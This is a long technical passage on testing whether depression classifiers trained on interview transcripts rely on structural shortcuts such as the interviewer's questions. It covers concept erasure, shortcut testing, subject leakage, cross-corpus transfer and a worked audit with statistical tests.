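Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 0.80. It falls to 0.68 when a team erases question type from the classifier's internal representations, but averages 0.79 when the team erases the same number of random directions. The difference of 0.11 may not be due only to reliance on the questions. Interviewers ask depressed people different questions, so erasing question type may also erase legitimate information about depression, which erasing random directions does not control for.

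In the invented clinic from earlier, the interviewer asked the therapy follow-up in 24 of the 30 interviews with depressed people and 14 of the 70 interviews with other people. A perfect classifier that used only the patients' language would flag 24 of the 38 people who got the follow-up (63%) and 6 of the 62 who did not (10%). LEACE forces the average score to be the same for those who got the follow-up and those who did not, so the classifier could no longer be perfect, even though it had never used the question.

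He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable. If the cue and the label are associated, erasing the cue across the whole population either destroys the linear signal for the label or leaves the cue detectable among people with the same label. Their medical example uses chest X-rays, in which a chest tube appears in 1,253 of the 3,196 images with a collapsed lung and in 170 of the other 16,041. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable within each diagnosis group, even though the erasure looked complete because a classifier for detecting the tube did worse than one given only the diagnosis.

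They propose a version of LEACE that equalizes the averages separately among patients with and without the condition. This is a linear form of the within-label condition that Veitch and colleagues derived for counterfactual invariance. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE, and the tube remained about as detectable within diagnosis groups. For a transcript classifier, this version is a fairer test of reliance on questions because it does not require depressed people and controls to look alike. It is still imperfect because the direction that separates depressed people from controls may partly coincide with the directions it removes.

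### Shortcut testing

Instead of erasing an attribute from one model, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained many models that encode it to different degrees. Their method, ShorT, checks whether an undesirable behaviour changes with the strength of the encoding. Their main example is a network that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and may use the patient's age as a shortcut. The test has five steps:

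1. Train the network for the diagnosis, freeze it, and train a linear probe to predict age from its last internal layer. A smaller error means stronger encoding of age.
2. Find the limits. A network trained directly on age was off by 6.4 years on average, and always guessing the mean age was off by 13.6.
3. Train new networks with a second output that predicts age. Multiply the training signal from this output by a positive number to strengthen the encoding of age, or by a negative one to weaken it. The negative version is called gradient reversal.
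4. Repeat for 25 multipliers and five random starting points, which gives 125 networks. Measure each one's diagnostic AUC and how much its error rates vary with age.
5. Discard networks with an AUC below 0.8, then correlate the probe's error with the unfairness of the rest.

A negative correlation means that networks that encode age better are less fair, which indicates a shortcut. The researchers also removed some training images to create one dataset with a larger age gap between patients with and without fluid, and another with almost no gap. They ran the test on a skin-disease model as well.

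| Task and data | Age gap (years) | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung fluid, original | 3.1 | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Lung fluid, larger gap | 11.2 | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Lung fluid, balanced | Near 0 | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Acne | 18.6 | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The contrast between the lung-fluid datasets is good evidence that the test responds to shortcuts. It also shows that we can learn little from encoding alone. Among networks that predicted age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on the larger gap were more than 20 times as unfair as those trained on balanced data. The acne result is less clear. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is not the main cause of the unfairness, but the correlation is close to the one they count as a shortcut in the original lung data.

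To adapt ShorT to question type, a team would need to replace age with a single value for each interview, such as whether it includes a therapy follow-up, and could measure how well the model encodes it by a probe's AUC. The team would also need a different measure of behaviour, because comparing error rates between people who did and did not get the follow-up would take far more data than most interview corpora have. Brown and colleagues had 17,723 test images, while only six depressed people in the invented clinic did not get the follow-up. The editing test that adds a therapy question to controls' transcripts would be more practical.

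The definition of a shortcut would also have to change. Brown and colleagues count an attribute as a shortcut only if using it does not considerably improve performance, because age can be a genuine risk factor. Ellie's follow-ups are a concern because they seem to improve performance on DAIC-WOZ, at least on the development interviews. A team would therefore have to judge performance on interviews that follow a different protocol. It would also have to confirm that its multipliers changed the probe's AUC over a wide range, since the correlation is unreliable otherwise.

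### Agreement among detectors

In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined many methods of finding shortcuts in representations. They tested 12 of them on artificial data in which they controlled how strongly a group attribute was encoded. When there was no shortcut, three of the 12 methods still flagged one every time. Counting a shortcut only when at least seven methods flagged it eliminated the false positives at every vector size they tried.

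This rule misses weak signals. At the smallest effect size, only five methods flagged the attribute, too few to meet the rule's threshold. The count of 12 is also somewhat misleading, because four methods never flagged anything in these tests and three always did, so the rule effectively required four of the remaining five to agree. Two of those five became unreliable with longer vectors, and at 512 dimensions both flagged every dataset that had no shortcut.

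The team then applied 13 methods to representations of real chest X-rays. Linear probes usually detected the patient's sex but never race, although several other methods flagged race. Cajas and colleagues take this to mean that race is encoded less linearly, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. On one of the two X-ray datasets, five methods flagged race. For three of the four models tested on that dataset, excluding the three methods that always give a positive result leaves two, one of which failed at 512 dimensions.

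The finding supports using several methods, provided the team first runs each one on data with no cue and drops those that raise false alarms. For interviews, the team could create such data by shuffling the question types among participants. Cajas and colleagues have not yet tested the toolkit on text. They also point out that detecting an attribute does not show that a model relies on it, even when several methods agree.

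### Training a model to hide the question type

Gradient reversal can also serve as a remedy. Zhang and Poellabauer (2025), in *Mitigating Interviewer Bias in Multimodal Depression Detection*, used it to make a depression classifier less dependent on the interviewer's questions. (In related work, Tabaraei, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2026), in *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection*, use adversarial training against differences between speakers.)

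Their model combines the text of each question with the text and sound of the answer. A small transformer then relates the question-answer pairs to one another and produces a vector for each pair. Three language models had sorted the questions into seven types by majority vote, including "open-ended", "supportive" and "specific probing". During training, a second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the question type from each vector. Gradient reversal pushes the main model to make this harder while it learns to predict depression. The main model in effect minimises

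$$L = L_{\text{depression}} - \lambda L_{\text{question}}$$

where each L is a prediction error and λ sets the importance of hiding the question type.

Zhang and Poellabauer measured the model's F1 scores by five-fold cross-validation on DAIC-WOZ, ANDROIDS and EATD, a Chinese corpus in which 162 student volunteers each answered three questions. They also used a version of DAIC-WOZ with extra training interviews, in which GPT-4o had rephrased the participants' answers but left Ellie's questions unchanged.

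| Version | DAIC-WOZ | EATD | ANDROIDS | DAIC-WOZ with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| No gradient reversal | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| No question-type labels | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The researchers take the higher score without reversal on DAIC-WOZ as a sign that question types are strong shortcuts there. The gap of 0.07 corresponds to roughly eight of 189 people, so it is probably not just noise. But the version without reversal still had a question-type classifier. Unless its training signal was cut off, that classifier would have trained the main model to encode the question type, and the comparison would be, in ShorT's terms, between a positive multiplier and a negative one.

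The model in the last row is closer to an ordinary one, because without question-type labels the adversary has nothing to predict and there is no signal to reverse. It scored 0.83, so hiding the question type lowered the score by only about 0.01. The results suggest that a model can benefit from question types when its training encourages it to encode them, but they are weak evidence that this architecture relied on them without that encouragement.

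The F1 scores on ANDROIDS are also hard to interpret because more than half the participants are depressed, so a program that always answered "depressed" would have an F1 of about 0.71. The full model's AUC of 0.80 shows that it learned something, but the differences in F1 mean little. Zhang and Poellabauer also ran Burdisso and colleagues' interviewer-only method on ANDROIDS and got an AUC of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.59, compared with Watawana and colleagues' macro-F1 of 0.97. The two teams prepared their transcripts differently, which adds to the earlier doubts about the "interviewer" text used to get the higher score.

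### What a change in score means, and what may remain

A lower score after adversarial training can mean that the earlier model relied on the cue, that the training removed signs of depression correlated with the cue, or that the two goals made training less stable. As with other retrained models, an unchanged score does not prove independence from the cue. A higher score on the same corpus suggests that the cue was mostly a distraction, or that the extra constraint reduced overfitting. Editing the therapy questions in the transcripts given to both models would help distinguish between these explanations.

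The adversary may also have been trained to predict the wrong thing. Zhang and Poellabauer give the question about a depression diagnosis as an example of "specific probing", and "do you still go to therapy now" would probably fall into the same category, as would a follow-up about someone's job. An adversary that predicts only the category does not train the model to remove information about which of these questions Ellie asked. It also processes one question-answer pair at a time, so it does little to remove cues such as the total number of follow-ups.

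Even the information that gradient reversal targets may remain in the model. Elazar and colleagues cite earlier work by Elazar and Yoav Goldberg, who found that gradient reversal did not remove all of it from a text model. Training only requires that one particular adversary fail to recover the information, so a new classifier may still recover it. In the X-ray experiments of Brown and colleagues, strong reversal brought the age probe's error close to that of guessing, but the probe was linear and might have missed information encoded nonlinearly.

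To look for such traces, a team can freeze the finished model and train new linear and nonlinear probes on participants the model has not seen. It should test the probes separately on depressed people and controls, because the chest-tube example shows that a cue can seem to have disappeared overall but still be detectable within each group. Zhang and Poellabauer do not report such a test, so it is unclear how much information about question type their model still contains. If a probe did find some, the team would still have to erase that information or edit the questions to learn whether the predictions depend on it.

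## Evidence from new interviews and from reviews of published studies

The tests described so far reuse existing interviews. Testing a classifier on new interviews checks for shortcuts more directly, but only if the new interviews differ from the old ones in the structural cues the classifier might rely on.

A random split leaves any shortcut in both the training and the test interviews. Collecting more interviews from the same clinic doesn't help either. In the invented clinic, where the rule "depressed if asked about therapy" is right 80% of the time, more interviews would only make the estimate of 80% more precise.

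### Splits that can expose a shortcut

A grouped split keeps all interviews that share an attribute, such as an interviewer or a site, together in either the training set or the test set. The team trains the classifier on all groups but one, tests it on the remaining group, and repeats this for each group.

| Left out | Shortcuts the test can expose | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Recognising individual speakers | Interviewers, script, site |
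| An interviewer | One interviewer's habits | Script, site |
| A site | Local staff, recording and recruitment | Script, if the sites share one |
| A protocol | Fixed questions and rules for follow-ups | Often the site and population |
| A corpus | All of the above at once | Cues that both corpora share |

Each group needs both depressed people and controls, or the team cannot calculate an AUC for it. Each group also has to be large enough for the AUC to be meaningful, which rules out many splits of a corpus of 189 people.

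If the team also has to choose settings, it needs a second grouped split inside the training data. *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis* (2026) did this with 106 interview sessions. It divided the participants into five outer folds for testing, then divided each training set into four inner folds for choosing settings. It kept each person's sessions in the same fold because they can share vocabulary and topics.

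Test sets should at least exclude people who appear in the training data, but this doesn't stop a model from relying on a script shared across interviews. The ANDROIDS corpus comes with splits that keep people separate, yet the interviewer-only models of Watawana and colleagues scored highest on it.

With E-DAIC, a team could train a classifier on the human-controlled interviews and test it on the autonomous ones. But a classifier that relied on the therapy questions might still do well, because both sets of interviews would share most of the script.

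### When the same person is in both sets

Some studies cut each interview into short pieces and split the pieces at random, which causes subject leakage because the same person can appear in both training and test data. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, measured the effect on DAIC-WOZ. They labeled each participant utterance of 10 to 30 seconds with the speaker's PHQ-8 total and trained networks to predict that total from sound, text or both. They set aside 20% of the participants as a test set, then ran five-fold cross-validation five times on the remaining participants, splitting either by utterance or by participant. These are the average errors on the validation folds, in PHQ-8 points.

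| Input | Split by participant | Split by utterance (leakage) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.98 | 3.60 |
| Text | 4.76 | 4.51 |
| Both | 4.90 | 4.06 |

Leakage made the sound model look much better, but its error on the test participants rose from 5.00 to 5.37. Training was set to stop when the validation score stopped improving. With leakage, the score kept improving as the network learned to recognise people, so training continued longer and the network overfitted. For text, the difference in error was small and not statistically significant. This makes sense because a person's voice stays much the same from one utterance to the next, while their words change with the topic.

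Danylenko and Unold also compared their networks with a program that always predicts the average PHQ-8 total of the training participants. They used the coefficient of determination:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here yᵢ is a true total, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the true totals in the set being scored. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting ȳ every time. The mean predictor scored −0.100 on the test participants because it used the average of the training participants, which was different. Without leakage, the sound model did very slightly better than the mean predictor, with an R² of −0.058 and an error of 5.00 points against 5.15. The model that used both inputs did slightly worse, with an R² of −0.147. The abstract's claim that models without leakage consistently did worse than the mean predictor is therefore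 not quite right.

These weak results provide little evidence about classifiers that read whole interviews. Most 20-second passages probably contain no sign of how depressed the speaker is, and the researchers suggest that severity is better modelled at the interview level.

*Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect in a more tightly controlled experiment, also on DAIC-WOZ audio. The experiment compared two training sets of the same size on the same test set. In the first, all 5,117 segments came from people outside the test set. The second replaced 714 of them (14%) with different segments from the 38 test speakers, and one network's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 97.7%. Training the network to hide the speaker's identity, by the gradient reversal method described earlier, lowered the 97.7% only to 94.8%. A classifier could still identify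 the speaker from that network's representations 67% of the time, compared with less than 3% by guessing.

### What reviews found in published studies

Before running their experiment, Danylenko and Unold reviewed studies that predict depression severity on DAIC-WOZ. They searched for work up to September 2025 and assessed 66 papers in detail.

| Finding | Papers (of 66) |
|---|---|
| Gave the model the interviewer's turns | 28 |
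| Did not say whether they did | 17 |
| Reported a score on a held-out test set | 20 |
| Relied on a single training run | 54 |
| Had subject leakage | At least 6 |
| Documented the data split too poorly to rule leakage out | 16 |
| Made their code public | 10 |

Only 21 papers clearly excluded the interviewer's turns. The 28 that used them don't necessarily have inflated scores, since a model can use a question to interpret the answer. But most of these papers report so little that few of the 28 can have shown whether their model does this or uses the questions as a shortcut. Sixty-one of the 66 papers failed at least one of the review's basic documentation requirements.

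According to the review, the lowest errors among the remaining five papers (3.76 points on the development set and 3.66 on the test set) came from models that used the interviewer's turns. But all three text studies used those turns, and the other two studies used sound or video, so the better results could come from the interviewer's questions or simply from using text.

In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues re-examined 25 studies that detect depression from audio, 20 of which used DAIC-WOZ. They concluded that 12 had leakage or were at high risk of it. For two of these, the only evidence given is that the training and validation curves "match suspiciously", so the true number may be lower. The problem of single training runs is better documented, as only one of the 25 studies averaged its results over several random seeds (numbers that determine how a program shuffles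 data and sets a model's starting values). When Sha and colleagues ran a simple classifier with 50 seeds, which also changed the data split, its accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.76.

They also found no reliable sign of depression in a newer collection of recordings from 833 people. The main result comes from people reading a set passage aloud, so it doesn't apply to classifiers that use what patients choose to say.

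For text, *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 129 results from 123 publications. DAIC-WOZ and related datasets account for 73 of them, so a shortcut in Ellie's script could affect more than half of this literature. Across datasets, classifiers had an average accuracy of 0.84 on structured clinical interviews, 0.75 on answers to open-ended questions and 0.70 on conversations with therapists. Fisher and colleagues suggest that direct questions about mood bring out clearer signs of depression in people's language, but follow-up questions that depend on the answers would produce the same pattern. The therapy average comes from only two studies and has a confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.84. The datasets also differ in how common depression is.

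### Pooling several corpora

A team that finds DAIC-WOZ too small may combine it with other corpora. If depression is more common in some corpora than in others, this can create a new shortcut, because a classifier can recognise the corpus and base its prediction on that.

Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, worked out how much a classifier could gain in this way. Suppose it gives everyone in a corpus the same score, equal to the share of people there who are depressed. Its AUC is then

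$$\text{AUC}_{\text{corpus}} = \frac{\sum_{p_j > p_k} P_j N_k + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{p_j = p_k} P_j N_k}{P N}$$

where P_j is the number of depressed people in corpus j, N_k the number of controls in corpus k, p the share of depressed people in each, and P and N the overall totals. The sums run over all pairs of corpora, including each corpus paired with itself.

For example, one clinic might have 50 depressed people and 50 controls, and another 10 depressed people and 90 controls. Suppose a classifier gives everyone at the first clinic the same score and everyone at the second the same lower score. There are 8,400 possible pairs of a depressed person and a control. The classifier correctly ranks the 4,500 pairs in which the depressed person is from the first clinic and the control is from the second. It ties on the 3,400 pairs from the same clinic, which count half, and gets the other 500 wrong.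 Its AUC is 0.74, although it cannot distinguish between people at the same clinic. In transcripts, one interviewer's stock phrase might be enough to identify the clinic.

Polak and colleagues pooled five depression corpora with a total of 590 speakers in three languages. The share of speakers with depression ranges from 11% to 52% across the corpora. The formula gives 0.697 for this pooled data. Their classifiers identified which corpus a recording came from by sound alone at least 97.5% of the time, so they could have used corpus identity as a shortcut for predicting depression.

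To check whether the depression classifiers relied on which corpus a recording came from, the researchers compared ordinary cross-validation on the pooled data with a test that left out one corpus at a time. For one speech network, WavLM-Base, the AUC was about 0.21 higher in cross-validation than when the test corpus was left out of training. The gap fell to 0.02 after they removed people until depression was equally common in every corpus, but stayed at 0.21 when they removed a similar number of people and kept the depression rates the same. The interval around 0.02 is −0.07 to 0.12, so some advantage may remain, but most of the gap evidently came from the different rates of depression.

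The formula needs only participant counts, so it works equally well for text. It can also compare groups within one corpus. It gives only 0.52 for the human-controlled and autonomous interviews in E-DAIC, where depression is about equally common in both groups. A team could run the same calculation for sites or interviewers before training a model.

### Text classifiers on a different corpus

Few studies have tested a trained text classifier on interviews collected by other researchers. The most thorough recent one is by Ishikawa and Duke, who rebuilt a published classifier for CMDC, a Chinese corpus of semi-structured interviews with 78 people. The classifier uses a Chinese language model to turn each question and its answer into a vector, applies logistic regression, and averages the probabilities for each person. In cross-validation where no person appeared in both the training and test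 sets, its F1 was about 0.95 and AUC about 0.98.

Ishikawa and Duke then ran the model without retraining on two other Chinese corpora, MODMA and PDCH. In PDCH, clinicians rated each patient on the Hamilton depression scale. The scale has no single agreed cut-off for this purpose, so the researchers tried three.

| Test data | People | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODMA | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
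| PDCH, depressed at 8 or more | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
| PDCH, depressed at 17 or more | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| PDCH, depressed at 24 or more | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |

The macro-F1 scores are very low mostly because the threshold that worked on CMDC did not work on the other datasets. All three PDCH scores are exactly what a classifier would get by labelling all 62 people "not depressed", if 9, 35 and 50 of them fell below the three cut-offs. If so, macro-F1 more than tripled from the lowest cut-off to the highest although no prediction changed. The MODMA score is also consistent with a classifier that gave all 36 people the same label.

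AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also fell sharply. The PDCH values are close to chance. On MODMA, the standard error is almost 0.1 by a standard formula, so even the AUC of 0.672 is less than two standard errors above chance. The classifier had learned very little that carried over to these interviews.

Ishikawa and Duke also tested a published system that combines text and sound and has a macro-F1 of 0.955 on ANDROIDS, the corpus it was built for. Its text component had an AUC of 0.553 on E-DAIC (English) and 0.288 on CMDC (Chinese). That component uses a language model trained for Italian, so its failure on these two corpora is unsurprising.

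### Dementia recordings: the Pitt corpus and its descendants

The widely used dementia datasets ADReSS, ADReSSo and ADReSS-M all use recordings from the Pitt corpus, so a good score on all three is not evidence of good transfer. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested on an independent collection, the Lu corpus. It has 56 recordings of people describing the same Cookie Theft picture, including 27 from people with Alzheimer's disease.

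The researchers tested whether removing background noise helps or harms transfer. The Pitt corpus has an original and a noise-reduced version of the same 552 recordings. ADReSS (156 recordings) and ADReSSo (237) are noise-reduced, while ADReSS-M has the same recordings as ADReSSo without noise reduction. The researchers trained three kinds of audio model on 80% of each dataset, then tested each model on Lu and on the remaining 20%, which had no speakers in common with the training data. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

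Models trained on noise-reduced data often did better on their own dataset but worse on Lu. The best result on the original Lu recordings was a macro-F1 of 0.745, roughly 42 of 56 correct, from a model trained on the unprocessed Pitt recordings. A model trained on ADReSSo reached 0.743 after the researchers also cleaned the Lu recordings. These scores differ by much less than one recording, so the second model seems to have needed test data that resembled its training data.

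The comparison between the two versions of Pitt is the most informative because only the processing differs. ADReSS has fewer than a third as many recordings as Pitt, which alone could explain its poor transfer. To check the effect of processing further, the team cleaned the original Pitt recordings with five methods of its own. Cleaning both the training and test data worked better than cleaning only the training data, but leaving both uncleaned worked better still.

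The unprocessed recordings transferred best, which is a little surprising because models in earlier work identified Alzheimer's disease almost perfectly from silence in the Pitt corpus alone. A model that relied on the noise in those silent segments should have done very well on Pitt and badly on Lu. Sun and colleagues' models apparently didn't rely on it much, perhaps because they also had speech to use.

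Two results of this audio study also matter for transcripts. First, processing the same recordings differently was enough to change how well a classifier transferred, and transcripts also go through a lot of processing, such as merging turns or renaming speakers. Second, adding transcripts did not stop a model's performance from dropping when the audio changed. Sun and colleagues gave a general audio-language model both the recordings and the transcripts, without training it on them. Its macro-F1 was 0.65 with the original Pitt audio and 0.48 with the noise-reduced audio, because it wrongly labelled far more of the healthy people as having dementia.

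Lu is also a limited test for structural cues. Its participants do the same task as those in Pitt, and an examiner would probably also help someone who was struggling, so a classifier that relied on the examiner's help could still transfer well to Lu.

### Other reasons for poor transfer

A classifier can fail on a new corpus without having used a shortcut. In the PDCH results, the same predictions scored from 0.127 to 0.446 depending on how the label was defined. A questionnaire total, a clinician's rating and a formal diagnosis also identify partly different people.

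The topic of conversation also affects predictions. Ishikawa and Duke used a language model to find passages in E-DAIC where participants talked a lot about symptoms and passages where they hardly did, then gave both kinds to a text classifier. Its predicted probability of depression averaged 0.42 higher for the symptom-heavy passages than for the others from the same person, while an audio classifier's predictions barely differed between the two. If a new interviewer spends less time on mood and sleep, this text classifier will give lower probabilities to everyone. This error would occur even though the classifier uses what patients say, as its designers intended.

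Transcription and segmentation can cause similar problems. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025), a study across corpora and languages, found that RoBERTa text features did better than chance in both main tasks, but that text models were disappointing overall. It suggests that the short, automatically cut segments may have hurt the text models' performance. It also lists language, the method of assessing depression and recording differences as influences that nobody has yet separated.

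Some of these explanations are easy to check. If AUC stays high but F1 drops sharply, the problem is the threshold. To find out whether the new corpus is just harder, a team can train and test a second classifier within it. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) has a good design for this, though it studies faces. It trains on a German trial and tests on E-DAIC, then does the reverse, and compares each result with that of a model trained and tested within one corpus on the same fixed splits. If the second classifier does well where the original fails, the new interviews contain usable signs of depression that the original missed.

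None of this evidence identifies a structural shortcut, because the corpora differ in language, population, labels and transcription as well as protocol. A clean test would change only the protocol. A clinic could randomly assign patients to the usual script or to one in which everybody gets the same follow-up questions, then test an existing classifier on both groups. The groups would otherwise differ only by chance. If a classifier that uses both speakers' words did much worse under the new script while one that uses only the participant's words did not, the change in questions would probably be the cause. None of the studies reviewed here has run this test, which would need a fair number of patients. With 200 patients in each group, 60 of them depressed, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.80, the trial could reliably detect only a fall in AUC of about 0.15 or more.

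### When the score holds up

A classifier that transfers well to new interviews may still rely on structural cues. Fisher and colleagues list a Romanian depression classifier with an accuracy of 0.84 on both its original test set and 765 new people. The same chatbot interviewed both groups, so any cue in its script would have been present both times. The result is good evidence that the classifier works with that chatbot.

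A study of suicide risk is more interesting because different interviewers conducted the training and test interviews. Cohen, Wright-Berryman and colleagues (2022), in *Integration and Validation of a Natural Language Processing Machine Learning Suicide Risk*, trained a classifier on 440 interviews from earlier studies, mostly in the Midwestern United States. The classifier used only counts of the participants' words and short phrases. They then tested it on 70 new interviews recorded in two emergency departments in the Southeast during the COVID-19 pandemic. The AUC was 0.82 in cross-validation on the old interviews and 0.81 on the new ones.

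In the new study, four licensed clinicians interviewed the 37 suicidal patients, and two research coordinators interviewed the 33 controls. In the earlier studies, coordinators interviewed both groups. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in staff could have influenced the results, but argue that the stable AUC suggests the interviewer does not play a significant role.

Part of this argument is correct. Because coordinators had interviewed everyone in the training data, the classifier could not have learned the shortcut that patients who talk to clinicians are suicidal.

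The interviewers may still have affected the new AUC of 0.81. A clinician who assesses suicidal patients every day may get them to talk more openly about death or hospital than a coordinator would, and the classifier already associates such words with risk. If the new region and the pandemic lowered the AUC by 0.06 and the clinicians raised it by 0.05, the effects would nearly cancel and the AUC would still be 0.81.

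The difference between the old and new controls is a reason to suspect that something was inflating the score. Nearly half of the controls in the old studies had a mental illness but were not suicidal. The new controls had no history of mental illness or suicide risk, which makes them easier to tell apart from suicidal patients. The AUC should therefore have risen if the classifier worked as well as before.

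Word counts in the new interviews are also consistent with an interviewer effect. Suicidal patients said 485 words on average and controls said 723, whereas the groups in the training data did not differ significantly. The interviews were about equally long (7.1 and 7.8 minutes), so the suicidal patients said fewer words per minute. The clinicians may have talked more, or these patients may have been more unwell than those in the old studies. The interviewers' word counts would help decide between these explanations, but the study doesn't report them.

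Performance was also less stable than the AUC suggests. The AUC's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 0.91, so performance may have dropped considerably. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier found 54% of the suicidal patients, down from 63%, and its probabilities matched the outcomes less well than before. Clarigent Health, which employs two of the researchers, funded the study.

No reanalysis of the 70 interviews can separate the effect of the staff from the effect of the patients' condition, because no interviewer saw both suicidal patients and controls. The interviews would be even less suitable as training data, since a classifier could get every label right by recognising which kind of staff member was asking the questions. The remedy is to have each interviewer see both groups, preferably without knowing in advance who belongs to which.

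## Combining the tests in an audit of one classifier

No single kind of test rules out every explanation for a good score, so a team needs to combine several before it trusts a classifier. The audit below and its results are invented.

A group of clinics has transcripts of 200 interviews, one per person, and 60 of these people scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Eight interviewers conducted 25 interviews each, including six to nine with depressed people. The interviewers all used the same semi-structured guide but decided for themselves when to ask follow-up questions. The classifier is a transformer that takes both speakers' words as input. In eight-fold cross-validation, its macro-F1 is 0.84. It correctly flags 46 of the 60 depressed people and wrongly flags 12 of the 140 controls.

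### The order of the tests

Before training anything, the team lists the cues that the interview protocol could create. This takes an afternoon with the interview guide and someone who has conducted the interviews.

| Feature of the protocol | Possible cue | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewers ask about treatment only after some answers | Which follow-ups appear | Interviewer-only model |
| Interviewers decide when to move on | Number and length of turns | Structure-only model |
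| Some interviewers may have read a referral note | Any change in how they ask | Leave out interviewers |
| Interviewers saw different shares of depressed people | An interviewer's stock phrases | Count people per interviewer |

The team can assess the last row immediately. By the formula Polak and colleagues used for pooled corpora, a classifier that only recognised the interviewer would have an AUC of 0.54, so this cue alone predicts the label only slightly better than chance here.

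Simple baselines come next because they show which cues predict the label. Edits follow because they require a suspected cue to edit. Inspecting the model comes after the edits because its results are harder to interpret, and its main use is to find cues that nobody listed. New data come last, although they provide the strongest evidence, because the cause of a poor score on new interviews is unclear from the score alone. If a team keeps returning to the same interviews to find the cause, the interviews gradually become a development set.

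Before looking at any results, the team writes down three main comparisons and what will count as a warning.

| Comparison | Warning |
|---|---|
| Full model against interviewer-only model | The 95% interval for the full model's advantage in macro-F1 includes values below 0.05 |
| Masked follow-ups against matched random masking | Masking the follow-ups flips at least 5 percentage points more predictions |
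| Familiar against unfamiliar interviewers | The full model loses at least 0.10 and the participant-only model loses less than 0.05 |

These thresholds are judgements, and another team might reasonably choose others. A team has to fix them in advance because people who have spent a year on a model can find almost any gap acceptable. The first rule also requires positive evidence before the classifier can pass, so a small corpus with wide intervals produces a warning.

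Making three comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm, so the team uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, as Danylenko and Unold did in their leakage experiment. The team compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

### Baselines

The first baseline is a shuffled-label control. The team shuffles the 200 labels among the participants, repeats the whole procedure and scores the result against the shuffled labels. Over 20 shuffles the average macro-F1 is 0.49, about what guessing would give, so a faulty procedure is unlikely to explain the 0.84. The shuffled runs would have scored well above 0.50 if, for example, the team had chosen its vocabulary using the labels of all 200 people. The same would be true if the team had picked the best of 100 settings on the test folds, provided each shuffled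 run repeated that selection. The control can't detect shortcuts, because shuffling also breaks the link between the questions and the diagnosis.

The structure-only model, a logistic regression on turn counts and lengths, scores 0.62. To see whether this could be luck, the team runs a permutation test, which compares the real score with the scores from shuffled labels:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

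Logistic regression is fast enough for 999 shuffles. Four of them score 0.62 or higher, so p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. (With the transformer's 20 shuffles, p could not be lower than 1/21, or 0.048.) The form of these interviews therefore predicts depression, but far too weakly to explain the score of 0.84 by itself. Some aspects of form, such as short answers, may also reflect real symptoms.

The participant-only model scores 0.71, finding 37 depressed people and wrongly flagging 27 controls. So the participants' words are informative, and the interviewers' words add 0.13. At this point, the gain could come from the questions helping the model interpret the answers or from the questions revealing the diagnosis on their own.

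The interviewer-only model scores 0.80 without access to the patients' answers, which makes the second explanation look much more likely. It correctly identifies 43 depressed people and wrongly flags 17 controls, making 34 errors in total, compared with the full model's 26. However, the full model could still be basing its predictions on the patients' answers and match the interviewer-only model's predictions only by coincidence.

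The saved predictions offer an easy way to check this. The two one-speaker models give different predictions for 62 people, so the full model's prediction must match one of them in each case. It matches the interviewer-only model's prediction 49 times. The interviewer-only model is wrong in 23 of the 62 cases, and the full model makes the same mistake in 13 of those. This is suggestive, but the full model might have made some of those mistakes for other reasons.

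### Is the full model better than the questions alone?

The full model makes eight fewer errors than the interviewer-only model. Here are the predictions of both models for the same 200 people.

| | Interviewer-only right | Interviewer-only wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full model right | 162 | 12 |
| Full model wrong | 4 | 22 |

McNemar's exact test uses only the 16 people about whom the models disagree. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With n disagreements, of which the smaller share is c, the two-sided p-value is

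$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k} \frac{1}{2^n}$$

For a split of 12 to 4 this gives

$$p = \frac{2 \times (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1820)}{65536} \approx 0.077$$

When the two models disagreed, the full model was right three times as often as the other, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

McNemar's test compares accuracy, but the team's rule uses macro-F1, so the team also runs a paired bootstrap. Each repetition draws 200 people at random with replacement, keeps both models' predictions for each person drawn, and calculates the difference in macro-F1. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences runs from about 0.00 to 0.09. That includes values below 0.05, so the first warning applies. Separate intervals for the two models would be about 0.79 to 0.90 and 0.74 to 0.86, which overlap too much to be useful. The paired interval is narrower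 because the models share 22 errors, which largely cancel in the difference.

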